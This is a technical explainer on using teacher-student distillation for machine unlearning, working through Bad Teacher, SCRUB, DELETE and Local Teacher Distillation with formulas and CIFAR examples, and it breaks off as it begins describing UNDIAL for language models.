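# Teacher-student distillation as a machine unlearning technique

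## What unlearning asks for and what distillation does

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen training data or a chosen ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take this to cover any model trained on that data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the law has not settled this. Whatever the law requires, unlearning is technically difficult because training spreads the effect of each example across a network's numerical weights, and nobody can pick out the weights that hold it the way they could find a row in a database. Developers of large language models later took up unlearning for safety,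 because if a model has really lost its knowledge of how to make a weapon, no prompt can draw it out.

Distillation is an older technique that trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to turn large models into small ones that need less compute. Its use in unlearning rests on the idea that if a student learns whatever its teacher's outputs contain, then carefully choosing the teacher, or the examples on which the student copies it, might control what the student learns.

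### A classifier that has to forget rockets

In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) train a classifier on CIFAR-100, a public collection of tiny photographs. The dataset has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test pictures, grouped into 20 superclasses (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The classifier learns only the superclass labels, so the correct label for a rocket is "vehicles 2", which also covers lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors.

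Suppose the owner of this classifier has to make it forget rockets. The current network, trained on all the pictures, is the *original model*. The 500 rocket pictures are the *forget set*, and the other 49,500 training pictures, on which the classifier should keep working as before, are the *retain set*. A network trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the *retrained model*, also called the gold model, the oracle or the data-filtered model. It is certainly free of the rocket pictures' influence because it was never trained on them, but retraining takes about as much computation as the first training run. Unlearning is meant to avoid that computation, and researchers retrain mainly in small experiments, to have a model for comparison.

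Chundawat and colleagues experimented with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The original model gave the right superclass for 82% of rocket pictures and the retrained model for 3%, which looks like the expected result of forgetting. For babies, the fall was much smaller, from 93% to 82%. Boys, girls, men and women were still in the retain set under the label "people", and a network trained on them will recognise most babies without having seen one. For pictures of the sea, accuracy fell from 97% to 83%.

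So low accuracy on the forget set is a poor definition of success, and can even be a sign of failure. A classifier that labels every rocket "fruit and vegetables" has to recognize the rockets first, and Chundawat and colleagues argue that such consistent error shows the information is still there. An observer can also use the error to infer which pictures somebody wanted removed.

### Two goals under one word

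One thing the owner might want is to delete the influence of those 500 particular records. Success then means resembling the retrained model, whatever that model happens to do. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in its general form. Training is partly random, so a training procedure yields a distribution over possible models. Write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ for the model retrained on the retain set $R$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of each. Approximate unlearning requires

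$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be the same. The distance may compare weights or behaviour, and a paper can choose between them, but the reference is always retraining without the forget set.

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) recount two objections from earlier work to using a retrained model as the reference. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly identical weights, so closeness to a retrained model does not prove that the forget set has lost its influence. Second, retraining with slightly different settings can produce a noticeably different model, so a difference from one particular retrained model does not prove that the influence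 remains. Both objections are strongest when an experimenter compares one unlearned network with one retrained network, which is common because each further retraining requires another full run. Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that forgetting must be defined differently for different applications. For a user's privacy, the error on the forget set should be as high as the retrained model's and no higher. For examples whose labels carry a harmful bias, they want the error to be as high as possible.

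The owner might instead want a classifier that cannot recognise rockets, even after somebody tries to restore the skill. Most work on dangerous knowledge in language models has this goal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) redefines the forget set for this purpose as a collection of examples that demonstrate the unwanted ability. These need not come from the original training data, so fifty new photographs of rockets would do. The paper also changes the reference model, which must be trained on data with everything directly related to the ability filtered out, whether or not anyone had listed it. Unlearning succeeds if performance stays low after a determined effort to bring the ability back.

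In the baby-picture example, a classifier that still recognises 82% of babies meets the goal of deletion exactly, but fails almost completely if the goal is to remove the ability to recognise babies. In other cases, deletion is the more demanding goal. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on another model's written-out mathematical reasoning. If that material made the model better at mathematics in general, deleting its influence would take more than refusing to answer the original questions. The model would have to lose the improvement, even on problems that look nothing like the ones in the forget set.

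Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They consider it a reasonable compromise to keep the broad sense and add a qualifier, provided the qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence. The distillation papers use "unlearning" for both deletion and these other goals, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which goal was intended.

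### How distillation works

The standard account is Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every label $i$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. It is 1 in ordinary use, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the labels.

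Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a label, which gives only the correct class, such as "vehicles 2". In distillation the student is trained to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, the *soft targets*. If there were only three superclasses instead of 20, a teacher shown a picture of a tank might give 0.993 to vehicles, 0.0066 to large man-made structures such as bridges and castles, and 0.0004 to people. At a temperature of 4 the same scores become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Besides identifying the picture as a vehicle, as the label would, the soft targets show that it looks rather more like a castle than like a person. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will very seldom mistake for a garbage truck, but still far more often than for a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers hold much of what the teacher has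 learned about how things resemble each other, and raising the temperature makes these small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training.

The usual measure of how far the student is from its target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For teacher probabilities $t_i$ and student probabilities $s_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

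and it is zero only when the two lists are equal. If the student answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms (with natural logarithms) are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, and the divergence is 0.085. A student with no idea, giving a third to each label, would score 0.297. The order matters: with teacher and student swapped in the first case, the result is 0.092. Hinton and colleagues write their loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so training the student on either comes to the same thing. Where true labels are available they add a second, smaller term that rewards the student for getting them right.

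Their first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every picture of a 3 from the data on which the student learned to copy the teacher. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its errors occurred because training had left the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that label's score, much too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the value that gave the best overall result on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for pictures of other digits.

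This is a pleasant surprise for compression but a warning for unlearning. If the teacher knows about rockets, withholding the rocket pictures from a student does not stop it from learning about them, because the teacher's answers about tanks and tractors may be enough to teach it.

### Suppression and removal

A model's answers can also be misleading about what it has learned. The student with the low bias misclassified 133 threes before the correction and 14 after it, although the correction added no information about what a 3 looks like.

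*Suppression* is the name for this condition when an unlearning method causes it: the model no longer shows the knowledge in its outputs, but a small change brings it back. A classifier might keep all the inner machinery that responds to fins and exhaust flames, and have only its last layer altered so that rockets come out under another label. *Removal* means that the knowledge is no easier to bring back than it would be to teach to the retrained model. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, argue that measurements of outputs cannot tell one condition from the other. (The vocabulary is not settled. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for taking away the effect of training data, typically by retraining, and count filters that leave the model untouched as "suppression".)

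Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a stricter definition for single facts. Unlearning has fully removed a fact when the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed that fact, the remaining weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would be if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had been trained on data saying so. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data, and for a large network researchers have to estimate the mutual information indirectly, by attacking the model to try to recover the fact.

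Two kinds of test recur throughout the literature. *Membership inference* is an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. A *relearning test* measures how fast the lost knowledge returns when the unlearned model is trained a little further, usually on some of the forget set.

Membership inference suits the goal of deletion. Deeb and Roger point out that it estimates whether a record was absent from the training data, and that a model can know a fact without having seen that record. Relearning tests abilities more directly, but it needs a baseline. If a classifier recovers the ability to recognize rockets after 50 training steps, it may have kept the knowledge, or rockets may be easy to learn. Comparison with the retrained model shows which is true, but for a large language model there is usually no retrained model. Deeb and Roger add that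 some methods are designed to slow further training, which can delay relearning even when the knowledge is still in place.

### From repairing a model to making it forget

Some of the earliest unlearning methods that used distillation did not use it for the forgetting itself. In *Efficient Two-stage Model Retraining for Machine Unlearning*, Kim and Woo (2022) first train the original model on wrong labels for the forget set, using for each class the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, until accuracy on that set falls below chance. This "neutralisation" harms the rest of the model, so a second stage repairs it by distillation on the retain set only, with the original model as teacher and the neutralised model as student. After ten passes through the data, Kim and Woo drop the teacher and finish training on true labels alone. On CIFAR-100 with all 100 labels, the repaired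 model reached an average accuracy of 41.90%, against 38.15% for a model retrained from scratch.

Kim and Woo count data as forgotten when accuracy on it falls to chance, which would be 5% with 20 superclasses. They concede that a model that never saw the data may do better than chance, and the babies example shows how much better. The repair stage is also a weakness because its teacher still has everything it learned from the forget set. Hinton's experiment with the missing threes suggests that some of this could return through the teacher's outputs on retained pictures. Kim and Woo checked for forgetting by measuring accuracy on flipped and cropped pictures from the forget set, which would miss anything hidden by a shifted bias.

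Federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their data, has a version of the same method. The server subtracts the updates a departing client contributed during training, which damages the model, then restores its performance by distillation without using any client's data.

Later methods make distillation part of the forgetting itself. Some use it as a loss that edits the original model's weights. The student starts as a copy of the original model, and training pushes its outputs on the forget set either towards those of an untrained network, as in the Bad Teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues, or away from the original model's outputs, as in SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues. Others first apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a second network on the unlearned model's outputs. The second network may be new or a copy of the unlearned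 model damaged with random noise, as in UNDO, by Lee and colleagues.

An edited model keeps the weights that stored the original's information about rockets, changed only as much as the loss required. A damaged copy keeps part of those weights. A new student has none of them, so it can learn about rockets only from the teacher's outputs.

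## Distillation as a loss: Bad Teacher and SCRUB

In Bad Teacher and SCRUB, the student starts as a copy of the original model, so its weights contain everything that model learned about rockets. Training has to undo this while keeping the student close to the original model on retained pictures.

### Bad Teacher

Chundawat and colleagues use two teachers. The competent teacher is the original model. The incompetent teacher is normally a network of the same design with random weights. It has learned nothing, so it gives each of the 20 superclasses a probability of roughly 5%, whatever the picture. Each example $x$ carries an "unlearning label" $l$, which is 1 in the forget set and 0 in the retain set. Write $T_s$ for the competent teacher's probabilities, $T_d$ for the incompetent teacher's and $S$ for the student's. The loss for one example is

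$$L(x,l) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Only one of the two terms is active for each picture. For a picture of a tank, the loss moves the student's output towards the original model's, and for a picture of a rocket, it moves the output towards the untrained network's. The loss does not use the true labels.

To unlearn rockets, Chundawat and colleagues train for one pass over all 500 rocket pictures and 30% of the retained ones, which is 14,850 pictures. This takes about 60 updates if the batch size is 256, as it was when they trained the original model. The learning rate is 0.0001, or 0.001 when they remove whole classes, and the temperature stays at 1. They report that the method is about 70 times faster than retraining.

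Bad Teacher uses a random target instead of a wrong label so that rockets will not stand out by being consistently misclassified. But the retrained model would not produce random outputs either. It classified 82% of babies as "people", whereas a student that matched the untrained network perfectly would not systematically favour "people" for a baby. The actual student still chose "people" for 77% of them, although its probabilities were closer to the untrained network's than the retrained model's were. Training had probably flattened the student's probabilities without changing which class ranked highest. If so, the good agreement with the retrained model depends on stopping early, since more training would bring the student closer to its target and further from the retrained model.

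The share of retained data used also affects how far the student moves. In a supplementary experiment, Chundawat and colleagues made an activity-recognition network forget one person's smartphone recordings. After one epoch, its accuracy on that person's data was 94.5% with all the retained data and 98.3% with 30% of it. The smaller share gave the closer match here, since the retrained model scored 99.1%. Kurmanji and colleagues found the opposite with their own version of Bad Teacher, which they built for comparison. Test errors were too high with 30% of the retain set, so they used all of it and also raised the temperature to 4. They report that Bad Teacher forgot poorly and damaged the model, but those results are for their own version, written before any public code was available to them.

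The incompetent teacher supplies only random answers, so a source that needs less computation might work as well. Chundawat and colleagues tested this on a ResNet34 student, a larger relative of the ResNet18 in the earlier examples, with three sources of targets: an untrained ResNet34, an untrained ResNet18, and a generator that gives every label the same probability plus some random noise. After unlearning, the student recognised 1% of rockets with the ResNet34 teacher, 15% with the ResNet18 and 5% with the generator, against 4% for the retrained model. For mushrooms the figures were 5%, 1% and 11%, against 2%. Chundawat and colleagues call the differences negligible, although the rocket results differ by up to 14 points. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer one source over another, because the ResNet18 teacher came out furthest from the retrained model on rockets and closest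 on mushrooms. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to federated learning, where a client generates fake labels for its forget data from several untrained networks.

As a variation, Chundawat and colleagues used an incompetent teacher with a little knowledge, a network trained for one epoch on half of the retained data. It had not been trained on rockets, so its predictions about them should resemble the retrained model's more than random numbers do. This worked for rockets, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence) between the student's predictions and the retrained model's fell from 0.04 to 0.02. For mushrooms it rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The extra training also cut the speed advantage over retraining from about 70-fold to 20-fold.

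In the abstract, Chundawat and colleagues say the resulting model "doesn't contain any information about the forget data", which is a claim about its weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they point out that the student begins with all of the original model's information, and that accuracy on the forget and retain sets cannot show whether information about the forget data has left the weights. Their own measure of forgetting, the ZRF score, cannot show this either, because it compares the student's outputs with the untrained network's.

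### SCRUB

SCRUB is short for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound". It has a single teacher, the original model. Kurmanji and colleagues write $w^o$ for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed, and $w^u$ for the student's, and measure the distance between the two on an example $x$ by

$$d(x; w^u) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(f(x;w^o))\,\|\,p(f(x;w^u))\big)$$

where $p(f(x;w))$ is the list of probabilities from a network with weights $w$. They first tried simply making $d$ as large as possible on the forget set. The student's errors there rose, but so did its errors on the retain set. They therefore added two terms that protect the retain set, which gives the full objective:

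$$\min_{w^u}\ \frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x_r} d(x_r; w^u) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x_r,y_r)} \ell\big(f(x_r;w^u),y_r\big) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x_f} d(x_f; w^u)$$

Here $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of retained and forgotten examples. The $\alpha$ term is ordinary distillation on the retain set. The $\gamma$ term is ordinary training on the retain set's true labels, with cross-entropy loss $\ell$. The minus sign on the last term reverses distillation, so training pushes the student away from the teacher on forgotten examples.

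The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ determine how much of SCRUB's loss is distillation. Kurmanji and colleagues varied both between 0.1 and 3 and found the results fairly insensitive to them. They describe the label term as a small but consistent extra protection. But *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a later comparison of unlearning methods, uses the settings from SCRUB's source code, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. With those values, nearly all the protection of the retain set comes from the true labels, and the teacher serves mainly as something to move away from.

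Optimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, because one batch would pull the student towards the teacher while another pushed it away. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore separate the pushing and pulling into steps that alternate for a few rounds. In a "max-step", the student goes through the forget set once and moves away from the teacher. In a "min-step", it goes through the retain set once, with the distillation and label terms. Some runs finish with further min-steps to repair any damage. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and drops by a factor of ten during training, which they call crucial for controlling the oscillation.

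Very little of SCRUB's training is forgetting. To remove one class of CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100) from a ResNet, SCRUB runs two max-steps over the forget set in batches of 512 and three min-steps over the retain set in batches of 128. With 40,000 training images, about 4,000 of them in the forgotten class, this gives about 16 updates away from the teacher and about 850 on the retain set.

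SCRUB is sensitive to the balance between max-steps and min-steps. Kurmanji and colleagues show runs on a small five-class dataset in which max-steps alone ruin the model, and others in which equal numbers of both, without extra min-steps at the end, never reach a good compromise. With too few max-steps, the error on the forget set falls again while the student is training only on retained pictures. The min-steps may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. But the forget set in the small-scale experiments was 25 of the 100 pictures in one class, so the student may equally have relearned the class from the other 75.

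SCRUB by itself is designed to maximize error on the forget set. This suits the removal of harmful biases, but Kurmanji and colleagues define forgetting differently for each application. When the forget set consists of mislabelled images, the model should no longer confuse the classes whose labels were mixed up. For privacy, its error on the forget set should be only as high as a retrained model's.

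The privacy version, SCRUB+R, adds a "rewind":

1. Set aside a validation set with the same make-up as the forget set. If the forget set contains only babies, so does the validation set, but the original model never trained on these pictures.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the student, a checkpoint, after every epoch.
3. When training ends, measure the final student's error on the validation set.
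4. Go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

Suppose the error on the forgotten babies after four epochs is 7%, 12%, 20% and 45%, and the final student gets 19% of the validation babies wrong. SCRUB+R then returns the student from the third epoch, whose error is closest to 19%. The 19% is used as an estimate of a retrained model's error, so no model has to be retrained. The method assumes that the final student has forgotten as much as it can, so anything it still gets right about unfamiliar babies must come from the retained pictures. If the max-steps have also harmed its performance on babies it never saw, the reference error is too high and the method rewinds too little. Rewinding also cannot help when SCRUB stops before the forget error has reached the reference, which Kurmanji and colleagues list as a known failure.

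"Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" claims no theoretical guarantee for either version of SCRUB and says that this may make the method unsuitable for some uses. Guarantees exist for simpler models, but the paper argues that the methods offering them either do not apply to deep networks or perform poorly beyond small datasets.

### One rocket picture under both losses

A classifier with three labels (vehicles, structures and people) illustrates the difference between the two losses. For one image of a rocket in the forget set, the original model gives the labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, while an untrained network gives each about a third. The table shows each method's forget loss for several possible student outputs. Each method trains the student to minimize its own forget loss.

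| Student's answer (vehicles, structures, people) | Bad Teacher: KL from untrained network | SCRUB: minus KL from original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 (the start) | 1.08 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −0.72 |
| 0.01, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.91 | −3.84 |
| 0.0001, 0.50, 0.4999 | 2.43 | −7.98 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.51 | −0.32 |

Bad Teacher's loss reaches its minimum of zero when the student assigns each label a probability of one third, and it rises again if the student overshoots. SCRUB's loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probability of "vehicles" approaches zero. Only the min-steps, the shrinking learning rate and the decision to stop limit how far it falls.

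The direction and size of each update depend on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the student's scores. For $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)$, the gradient with respect to the student's score for label $i$ is $s_i - t_i$. Under Bad Teacher, the gradient starts at 0.57, −0.25 and −0.31, which lowers the score for "vehicles" and raises the other two. It shrinks to zero as the student reaches its target. Under SCRUB, the gradient grows as the student moves away from its teacher. Once the probability of "vehicles" is close to zero, the gradient for that score stays close to 0.90, the largest it can be in that direction.

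Later work casts doubt on maximising the forget-set divergence without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on the forget set, in a synthetic experiment and on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. The best results came at moderate values, and the paper concludes that explicitly maximising this divergence may be the wrong objective. *f-SCRUB* replaces the KL divergence in SCRUB with others from the same mathematical family. Some of these, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, cannot exceed a fixed value, so using one of them would give the forget loss a lower bound.

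The last row of the table shows how little SCRUB's forget term specifies. The student there is more certain than at the start that the rocket is a vehicle, yet its loss is lower because it has moved away from the teacher. In practice, lowering the loss this way matters less for pictures that the original model has memorised. If the teacher gives "vehicles" a probability of 0.999, the push on that score towards greater certainty can never exceed 0.001, while the push the other way can approach 0.999.

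### How SCRUB gets started

The SCRUB algorithm in Kurmanji and colleagues' appendix begins with a max-step, which is meant to move the student away from the teacher. The two are identical at that point, so $s_i - t_i$ is zero for every label and every picture, and the forget loss produces no gradient for any weight. Taken literally, the algorithm would leave the student unchanged for the whole first pass. The label term in the following min-step would then change the student slightly, and the second max-step could begin to move it away from the teacher.

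Two of their settings would make the student move away from the teacher sooner. The first is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update regardless of the loss. They set it to 0.1 in small experiments and 0.0005 in large ones. Even a tiny shrinkage makes the student differ from the teacher, and the push away from the teacher can then grow. The second is the Adam optimiser, which they found better for small experiments. Adam makes the effect of weight decay larger because it rescales each weight's update to roughly the size of the learning rate, and common implementations treat the decay as part of the gradient.

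The other is batch normalisation, a layer found in both of the network designs they use. It rescales the network's internal signals with averages from the current batch during training, and with stored averages when the network is only making predictions. If the student runs in training mode and the teacher in prediction mode, which is the usual arrangement, their outputs differ from the first batch onward even though their weights are the same. Both explanations are inferences from the published settings. Under either one, the student's first movement is an undirected side effect of training.

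Other researchers' versions of SCRUB avoid the problem, sometimes by changing the loss. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses the retain loss in even-numbered epochs and the forget loss in odd-numbered ones, so if the count starts at zero, the label term has already moved the student before the first forget epoch. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the forget step as gradient ascent on the task loss, which trains the student to get the true label wrong. For the rocket above, this lowers the score for "vehicles" from the first update. This method is reasonable, but it differs from the formula in the SCRUB paper, so results published under the name SCRUB may come from different losses.

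Bad Teacher starts with the opposite imbalance. Its forget term has a large gradient from the start, while its retain term is zero because the student still matches the competent teacher everywhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) analyses the same situation in language models trained to refuse instead of giving the unwanted answer. With a KL loss, the forget gradient is near its maximum at the start and the retain gradient is zero. The model lost general ability early in training and did not recover it. Replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence made both gradients small at the start and largely prevented this decline. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the calculation for the retain term is the same.

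### What the losses leave free

Every term in both objectives compares two models' output probabilities or compares one model's output probabilities with a label, and none measures what happens inside the network. Training changes the inner layers because the gradient passes back through all of them, but any weights that produce the right outputs achieve an equally low loss.

The rocket example shows how much this permits. Suppose the original network contains a signal $r$ that is 1 when the picture shows a rocket and 0 otherwise. The last layer turns this and other signals into scores. For the rocket above, scores of 3.81, 1.39 and 0 give the original probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If we subtract $3.81\,r$ from the score for vehicles and $1.39\,r$ from the score for structures, and change nothing else, the rocket's three scores all become zero. Each label then gets a probability of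 one third, the same as in the untrained network. For every picture without a rocket, $r$ is zero, so the output is unchanged.

In this simplified case, Bad Teacher's loss is zero on both sets, its minimum, and the rocket detector is untouched. Removing the two added numbers restores the original classifier. SCRUB allows the same solution with a larger subtraction. The more the last layer subtracts from the vehicle score whenever $r$ is 1, the lower the forget loss, while the retain loss does not change. Real networks rarely have such a clean signal, and training may not find this solution, but neither loss would penalise it.

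In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blocked this shortcut by freezing the last layer, so that only the earlier layers could change. They removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes without using any retained data, so they had to drop Bad Teacher's retain term. This reduced Bad Teacher left 18.8% accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class when all layers could change, and 24.8% when the last layer was frozen. Freezing also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 87.1% to 81.5%. For Boundary Expand, a method that assigns the forgotten pictures to an extra class and then deletes that class, freezing raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 15.0% to 69.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Boundary Expand forgets mainly in the last layer.

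Freezing the last layer helps check where a method makes its changes, but it does not make the loss stricter. The earlier layers then have to produce signals that lead that particular layer to the wrong output. Information about rockets could remain in a form that the frozen layer does not use, and a newly trained last layer might still detect it.

The federated method of Li and colleagues does include the model's weights in its loss, but to preserve knowledge rather than remove it. The loss penalises changes to the weights, which protects what the model knows about other data and keeps it useful. The penalty also further discourages changes to the model's existing internal mechanisms.

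### Better targets for the forget set

Later methods keep the basic arrangement, with a student that starts from the original weights, and look for a better target than random guesses. Zhou and colleagues take theirs from the original model itself. Their method, DELETE, sets the probability of the forgotten class to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Normalize}(\mathrm{Mask}_u(\mathrm{Softmax}(z)))\,\|\,q\big)$$

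Here $z$ is the original model's list of scores, $\mathrm{Mask}_u$ sets the entry for the forgotten class $u$ to zero, and $q$ is the student's list of probabilities. If "vehicles" is the class to forget, the rocket's target changes from 0.90 for vehicles, 0.08 for structures and 0.02 for people to 0, 0.80 and 0.20, so the ratio of structures to people is still four to one.

Zhou and colleagues justify this by splitting the KL loss on a forgotten picture into two parts. Let $p$ be the target, $p_u$ the probability it gives to the forgotten class and $p_{\setminus u}$ the total for all the others. Then

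$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}\big([p_u, p_{\setminus u}]\,\|\,[q_u, q_{\setminus u}]\big) + p_{\setminus u}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. The first part concerns only how much probability the forgotten class receives. The second concerns how the student divides the rest. Methods that train on a random wrong label also push the first part in the right direction, since they give the forgotten class zero. But a target of 0, 0 and 1 for a rocket discards the original model's view that rockets look more like towers than like people, and this distorts the student's handling of the classes it should keep. DELETE preserves those proportions.

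They tested each part by altering it. When the target left the forgotten class half of its original probability, accuracy on that class's test pictures rose from 0% to 76.8%. When they raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the remaining classes, forgetting stayed complete but accuracy on those classes fell from 95.0% to 76.9% at a temperature of 5 and to 18.8% at 15. At such temperatures the target is close to an even guess among the nine other classes, which is evidently very destructive without a retain term to repair the damage.

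That is also the main advantage of DELETE, since it needs only the forget set. With retain data, Bad Teacher does about as well as DELETE in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, with 0.3% accuracy on the forgotten class and 95.0% on the others. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB and Bad Teacher with retain data both kept slightly more accuracy on the other classes than DELETE did. Model owners who have deleted the old training data, or may no longer use it, would have good reason to choose DELETE, but it offers less to those who can still use the data.

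The mask also limits the method to forgetting whole classes. A retrained model that has seen no example of a label will give it almost no probability, so zero is the right target. Zero would be far off if the owner wanted to forget only the babies under the label "people", because the retrained model would still learn that label from other pictures. The four-to-one ratio is also a problem for deletion, because it comes from a teacher that trained on the pictures whose influence the owner wants to remove.

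Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study the case in which part of a class remains. They first examine how poor targets harm predictions on other pictures. In a simple linear model, they take one deleted example with feature vector $x_f$ and increase the model's error on it. The extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, is then, to a first approximation, proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$, the square of the overlap between the two vectors. If all vectors have the same length, a picture with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one has nine times as much extra squared error as a picture with a similarity of 0.3. This is also a problem for the reference point in SCRUB+R, because the validation pictures are chosen to be as similar as possible to the forgotten ones.

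Dolgova and Stich find a related effect for random labels in logistic regression, a basic two-class model. Training on retained data can restore agreement with the retrained model on the retained examples themselves, but not on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. Random labels average out to a flat target, which Bad Teacher supplies directly, so the argument should apply to its forget term too. But they did not test Bad Teacher or SCRUB, and proofs for such simple models are only a guide to how deep networks behave.

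The ideal target would be the retrained model's own predictions. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates these with a small network that trains only on the retained pictures most similar to the forget set:

1. Run the original model on all the pictures and record the signals that enter its last layer.
2. Average these signals over the forget set, and pick the retained pictures whose signals are closest to the average. These form the support set.
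3. Train a small teacher on the support set with its true labels. The teacher never sees a forgotten picture.
4. Let the teacher label the forget set. Keep its three highest probabilities for each picture and rescale them to add up to one.
5. Starting from the original weights, train the student on the retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's soft labels.

This resembles the partly trained teacher of Chundawat and colleagues, but uses deliberately chosen data. To decide how large the support set should be, Dolgova and Stich copy the original model, give the copy a single update that raises its error on the forget set, and see which retained pictures lose the most accuracy and are therefore the neighbours that need protecting.

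The main experiment deletes half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. The original model is a ResNet-56, and the teacher is a much smaller ResNet-8. A retrained model still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches because it had learned from the remaining ones. The student recognised 53.4%, with a spread of 8.4 points between runs, while random labels left accuracy at 73.2%. The whole distillation procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

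The results depended mostly on the choice of support set. A teacher trained on the nearest neighbours recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same as the retrained model. A teacher trained on randomly chosen retained pictures recognised 0.3%, and its student recognised 20.0%. With the most distant pictures, the figures were 0% and 15.9%. A single average works for couches because they look alike. For a mixed forget set, such as one customer's assorted photographs, Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping the pictures and perhaps training several local teachers. The loss still compares only outputs, so a better target brings the student's outputs closer to the retrained model's without requiring the inner layers to match.

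## Distillation losses for language models: UNDIAL and DUET

The methods described so far assume a classifier with a short, fixed list of labels. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. It is a classifier that makes a new prediction at every position, but unlearning does not remove any single token from its vocabulary. A model that should forget when the World Health Organization was founded still needs the token "1948" for other events of that year. Each position therefore needs its own target, and many positions in a forgotten sentence hold ordinary words such as "was" and "in", which the model should keep predicting as before. A target that gives every token the same probability, the equivalent of Bad Teacher's, would produce gibberish.

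UNDIAL and DUET both build their targets from the original model. UNDIAL changes the model's scores, and DUET changes its prompt.

### UNDIAL: lowering one score

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, start from a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that the model should no longer reproduce. At each position $t$ the original model computes a list of scores $z_t$ for the next token. UNDIAL subtracts a constant $\gamma$, the unlearning strength, from the score of the token that actually comes next, and turns the result into probabilities:

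$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t - \gamma\, e_{x_t}\big)$$

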